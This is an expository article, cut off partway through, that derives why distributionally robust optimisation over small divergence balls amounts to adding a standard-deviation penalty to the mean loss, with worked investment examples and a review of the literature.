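# Distributionally robust optimisation as variance control: its links to mean-variance optimisation and to empirical risk minimisation with a standard-deviation penalty

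## What are distributionally robust, mean-variance and penalised empirical optimisation?

Distributionally robust optimisation is a way of making decisions when the probabilities of the outcomes are uncertain. The decision-maker starts from an estimated probability distribution, defines a set of distributions close to it, and picks the decision that does best under the worst distribution in that set. The method was developed in operations research, the study of planning problems such as how much stock to hold, and is now also used in finance and machine learning. Two other methods handle uncertainty differently. Mean-variance optimisation, the basis of modern portfolio theory, balances the average result against its spread. Penalised empirical optimisation picks the decision that minimises the average loss on past data plus a penalty for how much the losses vary. When the set of distributions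 is small and of a common kind, the three methods solve nearly the same problem.

One small decision is enough to show all of them. An investor can split a sum of money between a share fund and a savings deposit for a year. The deposit pays 1 per cent for certain. The fund returned +12 per cent in five of the last ten years and −8 per cent in the other five. The decision $x$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction that goes into the fund, and the uncertain quantity $\xi$ is the fund's return. The cost of decision $x$ when the return turns out to be $\xi$ is its loss, $\ell(x,\xi)$. Smaller is better, so the loss here is minus the return on the whole sum:

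$$\ell(x,\xi) = -\big[x\,\xi + (1-x)\cdot 1\big].$$

If the investor puts everything in the fund, the loss is −12 in a good year and 8 in a bad year. The investor wants to minimise the expected loss $E_{P_0}[\ell(x,\xi)]$ under the true distribution $P_0$ of the fund's return, but $P_0$ is unknown and the investor has only the ten years of data.

### The sample average and its optimism

The simplest response is to treat the record as if it were the truth. The empirical distribution $\hat P_n$ puts weight $1/n$ on each of the $n$ observations, and empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the decision with the smallest average loss on them:

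$$\min_x \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(x,\xi_i).$$

Operations researchers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM) "sample average approximation". In the example, the fund averaged 2 per cent and the deposit 1 per cent, so the average loss is $-1-x$ and ERM puts everything in the fund.

On average, the empirical value of the decision that ERM chooses is better than its true value. Suppose two other funds each gain or lose 10 per cent a year with equal probability, independently of each other, and an investor sees one year of returns and buys whichever fund did better. The better return is +10 per cent with probability 3/4, so the chosen fund's observed return averages +5 per cent, but its expected return next year is zero.

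The general argument takes two steps. For a decision fixed in advance, the sample average is right on average. ERM, though, takes the minimum over all decisions on the sample at hand, and that minimum can never exceed the sample average of the truly best decision. Averaging over all the samples that might have turned up gives

$$E\Big[\min_x \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(x,\xi_i)\Big] \;\le\; \min_x E_{P_0}[\ell(x,\xi)].$$

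Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, present the robust approach as a cure for this optimism. The sample-average value was also optimistic in their simulation with 20 assets and normally distributed returns, which they repeated 1,250 times at each sample size. Different fields have found this effect and given it different names. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, list the optimizer's curse, error maximisation, optimization bias and overfitting. The investor cares about out-of-sample performance, the expected loss of the chosen decision on new data from $P_0$, and good performance on the old data does not guarantee it.

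### Charging for spread

Harry Markowitz's answer to the portfolio problem, from 1952, was to look at the spread of returns as well as their average. Written for losses, his objective is

$$\min_x \; E[\ell(x,\xi)] + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}[\ell(x,\xi)],$$

where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean and $\lambda$ says how much the investor minds it. In the example the standard deviation of the loss (the square root of the variance) is $10x$, so the variance is $100x^2$. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the objective becomes $-1 - x + x^2$, which is smallest at $x = \tfrac12$. Half the money goes into the fund.

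A close relative adds $k$ times the standard deviation to the sample average, and this is the penalised form of ERM that matters most here:

$$\min_x \; E_{\hat P_n}[\ell(x,\xi)] + k\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P_n}[\ell(x,\xi)]}.$$

The two penalties behave differently. Doubling the stake doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance. With a single risky asset the standard-deviation version therefore gives an all-or-nothing answer: the objective is $-1 - x + 10kx$, and the investor buys only the fund if $k$ is below 0.1 and only the deposit if it is above. (Several risky assets would normally produce a blend.)

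Markowitz's method is still the benchmark for newer ones. *Can robust optimization offer improved portfolio performance?* (2019), for example, compares robust portfolios with it in the Indian market. Its weakness is that the investor has to estimate the means and variances, and the optimiser relies most on the estimates that happen to be too favourable. *(Non-Parametric) Bootstrap Robust Optimization for Portfolios and Trading Strategies* (2025) cites a 1981 result by Jobson and Korkie that a portfolio holding every asset in equal amounts can have a higher Sharpe ratio (average return above the safe rate, divided by standard deviation) than the optimised one. One remedy in finance is to consider a set of plausible means and covariances and plan for the worst of them. Distributionally robust optimisation does the same with the entire distribution.

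### Planning for the worst distribution

The robust problem is

$$\min_x \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal U} \; E_Q[\ell(x,\xi)],$$

where $\mathcal U$ is the uncertainty set (many authors say ambiguity set) and the supremum is the worst-case expected loss. Usually $\mathcal U$ is a ball: all distributions within some radius $r$ of a nominal distribution at its centre, which is normally $\hat P_n$.

Suppose the record gives a bad year a probability of 0.5, but the investor will not rule out any probability from 0.4 to 0.6. If the investor holds any of the fund, the worst case is 0.6. The fund's expected return is then $0.4 \times 12 - 0.6 \times 8 = 0$, which is less than the deposit pays, so the robust investor holds only the deposit. The worst distribution depends on the decision. An investor who had bet against the fund would lose money in good years, so the worst probability of a bad year would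 be 0.4.

Rahimian and Mehrotra's review, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, places the method between two older ones. If $\mathcal U$ contains only the true distribution, the problem is ordinary stochastic optimisation. If it contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, only the worst outcome counts, and the problem becomes classical robust optimisation, which uses no probabilities.

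One defence of planning for the worst distribution, rather than for an average over the plausible ones, is that people already do something similar. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mixture. Gilboa and Schmeidler turned this aversion into a formal theory of choice in 1989, and Kuhn and colleagues treat that theory as an underpinning of the method. However, the theory describes a common attitude without showing that it is wise. If the ten-year record is accurate, the cautious investor gives up a percentage point a year on average, so the size and shape of the set of plausible distributions matter a great deal.

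### Measuring the distance between distributions

A φ-divergence compares two distributions through the likelihood ratio, the probability of an outcome under $Q$ divided by its probability under the nominal distribution $P$. It is the average, under $P$, of a convex function $\varphi$ of that ratio:

$$D_\varphi(Q\,\|\,P) = E_P\!\left[\varphi\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right] = \sum_i p_i\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right),$$

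where the sum applies when there are finitely many outcomes. The function satisfies $\varphi(1) = \varphi'(1) = 0$, so that identical distributions are at distance zero, and $\varphi''(1) = 1$, which fixes the scale. Two cases come up constantly. The χ²-divergence has $\varphi(t) = \tfrac12(t-1)^2$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has $\varphi(t) = t\log t - t + 1$, and for probabilities that sum to one it reduces to $\sum_i q_i \log(q_i/p_i)$.

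Let $P$ be the fund's record, with even odds of −8 and +12, and let $Q$ give the bad year probability 0.6. The likelihood ratios are 1.2 and 0.8. For χ², $\varphi$ is 0.02 at both, so the divergence is 0.02. For KL it is $0.6\log 1.2 + 0.4\log 0.8 \approx 0.0201$. The two values nearly agree because of the scaling, since every smooth $\varphi$ with $\varphi''(1) = 1$ is approximately $\tfrac12(t-1)^2$ close to $t = 1$. The KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.0204.

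Kuhn and colleagues explain the Wasserstein distance by picturing the two distributions as piles of sand. The distance is the least average distance that the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. This is the order-1 distance; order $p$ averages the $p$-th power of the distance travelled and takes the $p$-th root. Raising the probability of a bad year from 0.5 to 0.6 means moving a tenth of the sand 20 points, from +12 to −8, so the order-1 distance is 2.

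| Alternative to the record | Mean return | χ² | KL | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 with probability 0.6, +12 with 0.4 | 0 | 0.0200 | 0.0201 | 2 |
| −8 with probability 0.9, +12 with 0.1 | −6 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 8 |
| −10 with probability 0.5, +10 with 0.5 | 0 | infinite | infinite | 2 |

The bottom row holds the most important difference. There each observed return has slipped by two points, a small change by any ordinary standard, and the Wasserstein distance is only 2. The χ² and KL divergences are infinite because the fund has never returned −10 or +10, and no reweighting of the years on record can produce those numbers. A χ² or KL ball around the sample contains only reweightings of the observed points, whereas a Wasserstein ball also contains distributions in which the points have moved. (For some other divergences the distance to unseen outcomes is finite, and researchers often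 exclude those outcomes by an explicit condition.)

For a sample of size $n$, then, a distribution in a divergence ball is just a list of weights $q_1,\dots,q_n$ that are non-negative and sum to one, and the condition $D_\varphi(Q\,\|\,\hat P_n) \le r$ becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \varphi(n q_i) \le \rho, \qquad \rho = n\,r.$$

The radius $r$ is the average divergence per observation, and $\rho$ is the sum over all observations. In the example, each bad year's weight rises from 0.10 to 0.12 and each good year's falls from 0.10 to 0.08. Each year contributes 0.02 to the sum, so $r = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.2$. Kuhn and colleagues define χ² with $(t-1)^2$, and Duchi and colleagues set $\varphi''(1) = 2$, so a radius from either work must be halved to match the convention $\varphi''(1) = 1$.

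The central result is that, for a small radius, the worst-case expected loss over such a ball equals the mean loss plus $\sqrt{2r}$ times its standard deviation, up to an error that shrinks faster than $\sqrt r$:

$$\sup_{D_\varphi(Q\|\hat P_n)\le r} E_Q[\ell(x,\xi)] \;\approx\; E_{\hat P_n}[\ell(x,\xi)] + \sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P_n}[\ell(x,\xi)]}.$$

With everything in the fund, the mean loss is −2 and the standard deviation is 10, so the formula gives $-2 + 0.2 \times 10 = 0$, which matches the worst-case loss found above. The idea behind the formula, as Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) explain in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, is that a decision whose results are less spread out is less sensitive to errors in the model.

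### A short history

Researchers usually trace distributionally robust optimisation to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of the newsvendor, a seller who must order stock before knowing the demand. *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* assumes that the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand, and finds the order with the best worst-case expected profit over all demand distributions that fit. For decades, most work also defined the set of distributions by moments such as means and variances. Rahimian and Mehrotra credit the present name to a 2010 paper by Delage and Ye.

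Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, so a moment set always includes some that a long record of data would make implausible. In 2013 Ben-Tal, den Hertog and three co-authors proposed sets made of all distributions within a given radius of a reference distribution, measured by a φ-divergence. When the radius is zero, the set contains only the reference distribution, so one can study how the worst-case expected loss changes as the radius increases slightly from zero.

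Several groups answered that question within a few years of each other. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, studied how much model errors could change a simulated quantity, such as the waiting time of the hundredth customer in a queue. For a KL ball of radius $\eta$ and a quantity that depends on a single random draw, he found that the worst case exceeds the mean by $\sqrt{2\eta}$ times the standard deviation, plus smaller terms. Gotoh, Kim and Lim finished a first version of *Robust empirical optimization is almost the same as mean–variance optimization* (2018) in April 2015. They replaced the hard limit on distance from the sample with a penalty, and showed that a large class of the resulting problems is essentially equivalent to a mean-variance problem.

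Duchi and colleagues came to the expansion from statistics, while looking for confidence intervals for the best achievable expected loss. They proved it for general smooth divergences and showed that, under suitable conditions, the error is small for all decisions at once. This matters for optimisation because an approximation that holds for each decision separately could still fail at the decision the optimiser chooses.

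## Why does a small divergence ball add a standard deviation to the mean?

For the χ²-divergence and a finite sample, the formula follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality alone and is exact up to a radius computable from the losses. Any other smooth divergence is approximately a multiple of χ² when the two distributions are close, so the formula holds approximately for it too.

### The χ² ball on a sample

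Fix a decision and write $\ell_i$ for its loss on observation $i$, $\bar\ell$ for the average of the $n$ losses and $s^2$ for their variance (dividing by $n$). A distribution in the ball is a list of weights $q_i$. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, write each weight as the equal weight plus a change,

$$q_i = \frac1n + u_i .$$

The weights sum to one, so the changes sum to zero. The likelihood ratio is $nq_i = 1 + nu_i$, so observation $i$ contributes $\tfrac12 n^2u_i^2$ to the divergence, and an average contribution of at most $r$ means

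$$\sum_{i=1}^n u_i^2 \le \frac{2r}{n}.$$

No weight may be negative either, which requires $u_i \ge -1/n$. Leave that condition aside for a moment.

The expected loss under the new weights is

$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i = \bar\ell + \sum_i u_i\ell_i = \bar\ell + \sum_i u_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell).$$

Subtracting $\bar\ell$ inside the last sum costs nothing, because the changes sum to zero. What remains is a sum of products of two lists, the changes and the deviations of the losses from their mean. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that such a sum is at most the product of the lengths of the two lists, where the length is the square root of the sum of squares. The list of changes has length at most $\sqrt{2r/n}$ and the list of deviations has length $\sqrt n\,s$. Therefore

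$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i \;\le\; \bar\ell + \sqrt{2r}\,s .$$

Equality holds when the changes are proportional to the deviations and use up the whole radius, which gives the worst-case weights

$$q_i = \frac1n\left[1 + \sqrt{2r}\;\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{s}\right].$$

The worst-case weights increase linearly with the loss. An observation whose loss is one standard deviation above the mean gains a fraction $\sqrt{2r}$ of its original weight, and an observation two standard deviations above gains twice that.

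The derivation also explains why the penalty contains the standard deviation rather than the variance. The maximum of a linear function over a Euclidean ball is the ball's radius times the length of the function's coefficient vector. Here that vector lists the deviations from the mean, and its length is $\sqrt n$ times the standard deviation. The penalty contains $\sqrt r$ rather than $r$ because the divergence is quadratic in the changes to the weights, so halving every change cuts the divergence to a quarter. Even a divergence radius of 0.005 is therefore enough to shift the weight of an observation one standard deviation from the mean by 10 per cent.

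None of this depends on equal weights at the start. For any nominal distribution $P$ under which the loss has a finite variance, with $L = dQ/dP$,

$$E_Q[\ell]-E_P[\ell] = E_P\big[(L-1)(\ell-E_P[\ell])\big] \le \sqrt{2r\,\mathrm{Var}_P[\ell]}.$$

The inequality holds even if some weights are negative, so the mean plus $\sqrt{2r}$ standard deviations is an upper bound on the χ² worst case at every radius. Kuhn and colleagues prove the same bound using duality instead.

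### When the formula is exact

The bound is the exact worst case whenever the straight-line weights are all non-negative. The smallest loss has the smallest weight, so it is enough to check that one:

$$\sqrt{2r}\;\frac{\bar\ell-\ell_{\min}}{s}\le 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r\le \frac{s^2}{2(\bar\ell-\ell_{\min})^2}.$$

Take a sample of five losses: 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Their mean is 4, the deviations are −3, −2, −1, 0 and 6, and the variance is 50/5 = 10. At $r = 0.05$, $\sqrt{2r}/s = \sqrt{0.1}/\sqrt{10} = 0.1$, so each weight is 0.2 times one plus a tenth of the deviation. The loss of 10 goes from a weight of 0.20 to 0.32, the loss of 1 drops to 0.14, and the expected loss is

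$$0.14\cdot1+0.16\cdot2+0.18\cdot3+0.20\cdot4+0.32\cdot10 = 5,$$

which is exactly $4+\sqrt{0.1\times10}$. The weight on the loss of 1 reaches zero at $r = 10/(2\cdot 3^2) = 5/9$. Beyond that radius, the distribution that attains the worst case drops the mildest losses one after another and spreads the remaining weight in a straight line over the others.

| Radius $r$ | Mean + $\sqrt{2r}\,s$ | True worst case | Weights on 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 |
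|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.14, 0.16, 0.18, 0.20, 0.32 |
| 5/9 | 7.33 | 7.33 | 0, 0.07, 0.13, 0.20, 0.60 |
| 1 | 8.47 | 8.43 | 0, 0, 0.08, 0.17, 0.75 |
| 2 | 10.32 | 10.00 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |

At $r=2$ the formula gives 10.32, but the largest loss in the sample is 10, so no reweighting can average more than that. The true worst case stops rising at this radius, because the distribution with all its weight on the loss of 10 has a χ²-divergence of exactly 2. For this sample the error is small even at $r=1$, well past the radius where the formula stops being exact.

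The limit on $r$ depends on the best outcome in the sample, not the worst. Reflecting the five losses about their mean gives 7, 6, 5, 4 and −2, with the same mean and variance. The χ² worst case at $r=0.05$ is again exactly 5, but the best outcome is now six below the mean, and its weight reaches zero at $r = 10/(2\cdot6^2)\approx 0.14$, a quarter of the earlier limit.

Duchi and Namkoong turn the condition into a bound that needs only the range of the losses, $M$, the distance between the largest and the smallest value they can take. With $\rho = nr$,

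$$\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{n}s^2}-\frac{2M\rho}{n}\right)_{+}\;\le\;\sup_{Q}E_Q[\ell]-\bar\ell\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{n}s^2},$$

where the subscript + means that a negative value counts as zero. The error of the formula is thus at most $2M\rho/n$. Their proof shows that this happens in a rather all-or-nothing way. If $s^2\ge 2\rho M^2/n$, the formula is exact, since no deviation is larger than $M$ and so no weight can turn negative. If $s^2$ is smaller, the penalty itself is below $2M\rho/n$, and the lower bound says only that the worst case is no better than the mean. The bound is therefore cautious. For the five losses $M=9$, and the test $s^2\ge2\rho M^2/n$ certifies exactness only up to $r\approx0.06$, when the true limit is 0.56. At $r=1$ the bound would permit an error of 18 and the actual error is 0.04.

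The result is useful because, with $\rho$ held fixed, the threshold $2\rho M^2/n$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows while the sample variance settles near the true variance $\sigma^2$, so the formula is usually exact in large samples. Duchi and Namkoong state that the probability of exactness is at least $1-\exp(-n\sigma^2/(11M^2))$ once $n$ is large enough. Their printed requirement on $n$, roughly $44M^2/\sigma^2$, leaves out $\rho$, and the journal version, *Variance-based Regularization with Convex Objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2019), has the same omission. The requirement should be $44\rho M^2/\sigma^2$, which the proof uses. Without the factor of $\rho$, the theorem would apply to fair-coin losses of 0 and 1 with $n=176$ and $\rho=1000$, and would add about 1.7 to their mean, even though the worst-case mean of these losses cannot exceed 1.

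### Other smooth divergences

For a general $\varphi$, start from its Taylor expansion at 1. Since $\varphi(1)=\varphi'(1)=0$,

$$\varphi(1+t) = \tfrac12\varphi''(1)\,t^2 + \text{smaller terms}.$$

Close to the nominal distribution, then, the divergence is about $\varphi''(1)$ times the χ²-divergence, and a ball of radius $r$ is about a χ² ball of radius $r/\varphi''(1)$. Substituting that radius gives

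$$\sup_{D_\varphi(Q\|P)\le r}E_Q[\ell] = E_P[\ell]+\sqrt{\frac{2r}{\varphi''(1)}\mathrm{Var}_P[\ell]}+o(\sqrt r),$$

where $o(\sqrt r)$ stands for an error that shrinks faster than $\sqrt r$. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, state this for any strictly convex, twice continuously differentiable $\varphi$ and finitely many outcomes. The worst-case weights are again linear in the loss to this order, with $\sqrt{2r}$ replaced by $\sqrt{2r/\varphi''(1)}$.

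The Taylor argument has a gap because it describes only distributions close to the nominal one, while even a small divergence ball may contain distributions that make some rare outcome many times more likely. Kuhn and colleagues close this gap for a bounded loss by deriving upper and lower bounds on the worst case.

To bound the worst case from below, we multiply the tilt in the straight-line weights by a factor slightly below one. Because the loss is bounded, all the likelihood ratios then lie in a narrow band around 1, where $\varphi$ is at most a few per cent above its parabola, so this shrinkage keeps the distribution inside the ball. The worst case is therefore at least the expected loss under this distribution.

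The upper side has to cover every distribution in the ball at once. Define the conjugate of $\varphi$ as $\varphi^*(t)=\sup_z\{zt-\varphi(z)\}$. By definition, $Lt\le\varphi(L)+\varphi^*(t)$ for any likelihood ratio $L$ and any $t$. Choose a number $c$ and a positive number $\lambda$, set $t=(\ell-c)/\lambda$, average under $P$ and multiply by $\lambda$. The result is

$$E_Q[\ell]\le c+\lambda r+\lambda\,E_P\!\left[\varphi^*\!\left(\frac{\ell-c}{\lambda}\right)\right]$$

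for every $Q$ in the ball. Take $\varphi''(1)=1$ for simplicity. Near zero, $\varphi^*(t)$ is then approximately $t+\tfrac12t^2$. With $c$ equal to the mean, the right-hand side is about $E_P[\ell]+\lambda r+\mathrm{Var}_P[\ell]/(2\lambda)$, and the best choice, $\lambda=\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_P[\ell]/(2r)}$, makes this the mean plus $\sqrt{2r\,\mathrm{Var}_P[\ell]}$. A small $r$ means a large $\lambda$, so for a bounded loss $(\ell-c)/\lambda$ really is near zero and the approximation is sound.

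The assumption that the loss is bounded matters for some divergences. One example is the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, for which $\varphi(t)=t-1-\log t$. This function grows only in proportion to $t$, so moving a small probability $\epsilon$ onto an outcome adds about $\epsilon$ to the divergence, however rare the outcome was. If the loss is unbounded, nearly $r$ of probability can be moved onto outcomes with arbitrarily large losses, so the worst-case expected loss is infinite for every positive radius. This cannot happen around an empirical distribution, because a sample has only finitely many losses, but one enormous loss can still make the formula accurate only for very small radii.

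### KL and exponential reweighting

For the KL divergence one can solve the problem outright. Replace the hard limit on the divergence with a price: maximise $E_Q[\ell]-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)/\delta$ over all $Q$, where a larger $\delta$ makes departures from $P$ cheaper. Define the exponentially reweighted distribution

$$q^*_i=\frac{p_i\,e^{\delta\ell_i}}{E_P[e^{\delta\ell}]}.$$

Writing out the divergence of any $Q$ from this $Q^*$ gives

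$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^*)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)-\delta E_Q[\ell]+\log E_P[e^{\delta\ell}],$$

and after rearranging,

$$E_Q[\ell]-\frac1\delta\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac1\delta\log E_P[e^{\delta\ell}]-\frac1\delta\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $Q$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the maximum is at $Q=Q^*$:

$$\sup_Q\left\{E_Q[\ell]-\frac1\delta\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\right\}=\frac1\delta\log E_P[e^{\delta\ell}].$$

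This is the entropic identity. (The penalised problem on its left-hand side leads to a variance instead of a standard deviation, which is the link to Markowitz.)

The identity also solves the problem with a hard limit. Any $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le r$ satisfies

$$E_Q[\ell]\le\frac1\delta\log E_P[e^{\delta\ell}]+\frac r\delta,$$

whatever $\delta$ is, and $Q^*$ attains equality if its own divergence from $P$ is exactly $r$. So one has only to find the $\delta$ for which that is true. Lam writes the answer with the function $\psi(\delta)=\log E_P[e^{\delta\ell}]$. If the radius is small enough, the worst case is $\psi'(\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the positive solution of $\delta\psi'(\delta)-\psi(\delta)=r$.

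For the five losses at $r=0.05$, solving that equation numerically gives $\delta\approx0.091$. The weights are about 0.145, 0.159, 0.174, 0.191 and 0.330, and the expected loss is 5.05. The exponential weights are slightly larger than the χ² weights on the losses of 1 and 10, and smaller on the losses in between. They are positive for every finite $\delta$, so no weight reaches zero until the radius reaches $\log 5\approx1.61$, the KL divergence of the distribution with all its weight on the loss of 10. From that radius on, the equation for $\delta$ has no solution and the worst case is 10. With the KL divergence, the mean plus $\sqrt{2r}$ standard deviations only approximates the worst case, even at the smallest radii.

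Lam's proof requires the loss to vary under $P$ and $E_P[e^{\theta\ell}]$ to be finite for all $\theta$ in some interval around zero, which allows unbounded losses with light tails. If the tail is heavier, as with a log-normal loss, $E_P[e^{\delta\ell}]$ is infinite for every positive $\delta$, and the worst case over any KL ball is also infinite, although the mean and variance are finite. If the loss is normally distributed under $P$, $\psi(\delta)$ is the mean times $\delta$ plus half the variance times $\delta^2$, and the worst case is exactly the mean plus $\sqrt{2r}$ standard deviations at every radius $r$. Kuhn and colleagues point this out for linear losses of Gaussian variables.

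### The next term depends on skewness

Lam also finds the leading error. Let $\kappa_3=E_P[(\ell-E_P[\ell])^3]$, which is positive when the long tail is on the side of large losses. The expansion of $\psi$ begins with $E_P[\ell]\,\delta+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}_P[\ell]\,\delta^2+\tfrac16\kappa_3\delta^3$, so the equation for $\delta$ becomes

$$r=\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}_P[\ell]\,\delta^2+\tfrac13\kappa_3\delta^3+\dots$$

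Solving for $\delta$ in powers of $\sqrt r$ and substituting into $\psi'(\delta)$ gives

$$\sup_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le r}E_Q[\ell]=E_P[\ell]+\sqrt{2r\,\mathrm{Var}_P[\ell]}+\frac{\kappa_3}{3\,\mathrm{Var}_P[\ell]}\,r+O(r^{3/2}).$$

In the five-loss sample the cubed deviations are −27, −8, −1, 0 and 216, so $\kappa_3=180/5=36$ and the correction at $r=0.05$ is $36\times0.05/30=0.06$. The corrected formula gives 5.06, compared with an exact value of 5.05 and 5.00 without the correction. For the reflected sample $\kappa_3$ is −36 and the corrected value is 4.94, so here the plain formula overstates the KL worst case. Cutting the radius to a hundredth, 0.0005, divides the penalty by ten, to 0.1, and the correction by a hundred, to 0.0006, so the standard deviation dominates for small sets.

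For any smooth $\varphi$ with $\varphi''(1)=1$, the same calculation gives a second term of $-\varphi'''(1)\,\kappa_3\,r/(3\,\mathrm{Var}_P[\ell])$. The third derivative at 1 is 0 for χ², which therefore needs no such correction, and −1 for KL. For KL with its arguments swapped it is −2, which doubles the correction, and the exact worst case for the five losses is then about 5.1, compared with 5.00 for χ² and 5.05 for KL. The choice among the three hardly matters at this radius of 0.05. Gotoh and colleagues report that skewness also comes next in the penalised version of the problem.

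Lam's main interest was in a harder case, where the result depends on many independent draws from the same uncertain distribution, as the hundredth customer's waiting time depends on a hundred arrival gaps and service times. An error in the model affects all the draws alike, which makes the worst-case problem non-convex and hard to solve directly. For a result $h(X_1,\dots,X_T)$, define

$$g(x)=\sum_{t=1}^T E\big[h(X_1,\dots,X_T)\,\big|\,X_t=x\big],$$

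the expected result given that draw $t$ equals $x$, added up over all $t$. Lam proves that the first-order penalty is $\sqrt{2r}$ times the standard deviation of $g(X)$, not of $h$, and that one can estimate it by simulation.

Suppose the fund's yearly loss has a standard deviation of 10 and the KL radius is 0.005, so that $\sqrt{2r}=0.1$. The worst-case expected loss for one year then exceeds the mean by about 1. The expected total over ten independent years is ten times the expected loss for one year, so its penalty must be about 10. Multiplying the standard deviation of the total, $10\sqrt{10}\approx32$, by 0.1 would give only 3.2. The function $g$ gives the correct penalty because for this sum it is $10x$ plus a constant, which has standard deviation 100. The penalty is larger than 3.2 because random variation partly cancels over ten years, while an error in the distribution is repeated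 every year.

### From one decision to the best one

Even if the approximation is accurate for each fixed decision at a small enough radius, it can mislead when there are many decisions to choose from. Suppose lottery $m$, for $m=1,2,3,\dots$, has a loss of $-m$ (a prize) with probability $1/(m^2+1)$ and a loss of $1/m$ otherwise. Every lottery has mean 0 and variance 1, and by the exactness condition the χ² formula is exact for lottery $m$ when $r\le1/(2m^2)$. At a radius of 0.05, the formula gives $\sqrt{0.1}\approx0.32$ for lottery 100, but the true worst case is at most 0.01, since no outcome is worse than that. If the alternative is a certain loss of 0.1, the lottery is optimal in the robust problem, while the certain loss is optimal in the problem with the standard-deviation penalty. The same disagreement occurs at any smaller radius for a lottery with large enough $m$ and a suitably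 chosen certain loss.

What one needs is a single error bound for all decisions. Write $R(x)$ for the worst-case expected loss and $V(x)$ for the mean plus the standard-deviation penalty, and suppose they differ by at most $e$ for every $x$. If $x_R$ minimises $R$ and $x_V$ minimises $V$, then

$$V(x_R)\le R(x_R)+e\le R(x_V)+e\le V(x_V)+2e,$$

so the robust decision is within $2e$ of the best possible value of the penalised objective. The decisions themselves may still be far apart if the objective is nearly flat around its minimum.

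Duchi and colleagues prove a uniform bound of this kind for independent observations and any divergence function that is three times differentiable near 1. They assume that the set of decisions is closed and bounded and that the loss changes with the decision at a limited rate. That rate may depend on the observation but must have a finite second moment, as must the loss of at least one decision. With a radius of $\rho/n$, the largest error over all decisions, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, then converges to zero in probability. The penalty is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so it eventually becomes much larger than the error at whichever decision the optimiser picks. These assumptions exclude the lotteries, because no single random variable with a finite second moment bounds all their losses. For one fixed decision, a finite variance is enough, and the observations may be dependent if they come from a stationary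 ergodic sequence. The Taylor expansion in Theorem 8.4 of Kuhn and colleagues' survey allows any nominal distribution, but it also covers only one fixed loss, so it does not by itself justify comparing minimisers.

For χ² and bounded losses, a bound that is uniform over decisions takes little extra work. Duchi and Namkoong's two-sided bound is algebraic and holds for every list of losses with range at most $M$, so if no decision can produce a wider range, the error is at most $2M\rho/n$ for all decisions at once. Since $R$ never exceeds $V$ here, the robust decision's penalised objective is within $2M\rho/n$ of the minimum, rather than twice that as in the general argument. They also show that, with high probability, the two objectives are exactly equal for all decisions whose loss has a large enough variance. The threshold is $4\rho M^2/n$ plus a term that grows with the richness of the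 set of loss functions. If the loss variance at both minimisers exceeds this threshold, each minimiser solves both problems.

### Factors of two

Papers scale $\varphi$ differently, so the same result appears in the literature with and without a 2 under the square root. A ball of radius $\rho/n$ with $\varphi''(1)=2$ is the same as a ball of radius $\rho/(2n)$ with $\varphi''(1)=1$, so changing $\varphi''(1)$ from 1 to 2 while keeping the radius at $\rho/n$ changes the standard-deviation term from $\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}/n}$ to $\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}/n}$.

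| Work | $\varphi''(1)$ | Limit on the divergence | Added to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duchi and Namkoong | 1 | $\rho/n$ | $\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}/n}$ |
| Lam | 1 | $\eta$ | $\sqrt{2\eta\,\mathrm{Var}}$ |
| Duchi and colleagues | 2 | $\rho/n$ | $\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}/n}$ |
| Kuhn and colleagues | 2 | $r$ | $\sqrt{r\,\mathrm{Var}}$ |
| Gotoh and colleagues | any positive value | $\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt{2\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Var}/\varphi''(1)}$ |

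The set that raised the mean of the five losses from 4 to 5 has $\rho=0.25$ in Duchi and Namkoong's convention and $\rho=0.5$ in Duchi and colleagues' convention. Its radius is 0.05 when $\varphi''(1)=1$ and 0.1 in Kuhn and colleagues' survey. Gotoh and colleagues' formula for the penalty holds for any scaling of $\varphi$, but their printed worst-case weights omit $\varphi''(1)$ and are correct only when it equals 1.

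## When is robust optimisation the same as Markowitz's mean-variance problem?

A limit on the divergence adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean loss, whereas Markowitz's objective adds a multiple of the variance. The variance appears if we drop the limit and put a price on divergence instead:

$$\min_x\;\sup_Q\left\{E_Q[\ell(x,\xi)]-\frac1\delta\,D_\varphi(Q\,\|\,P)\right\},\qquad \delta>0.$$

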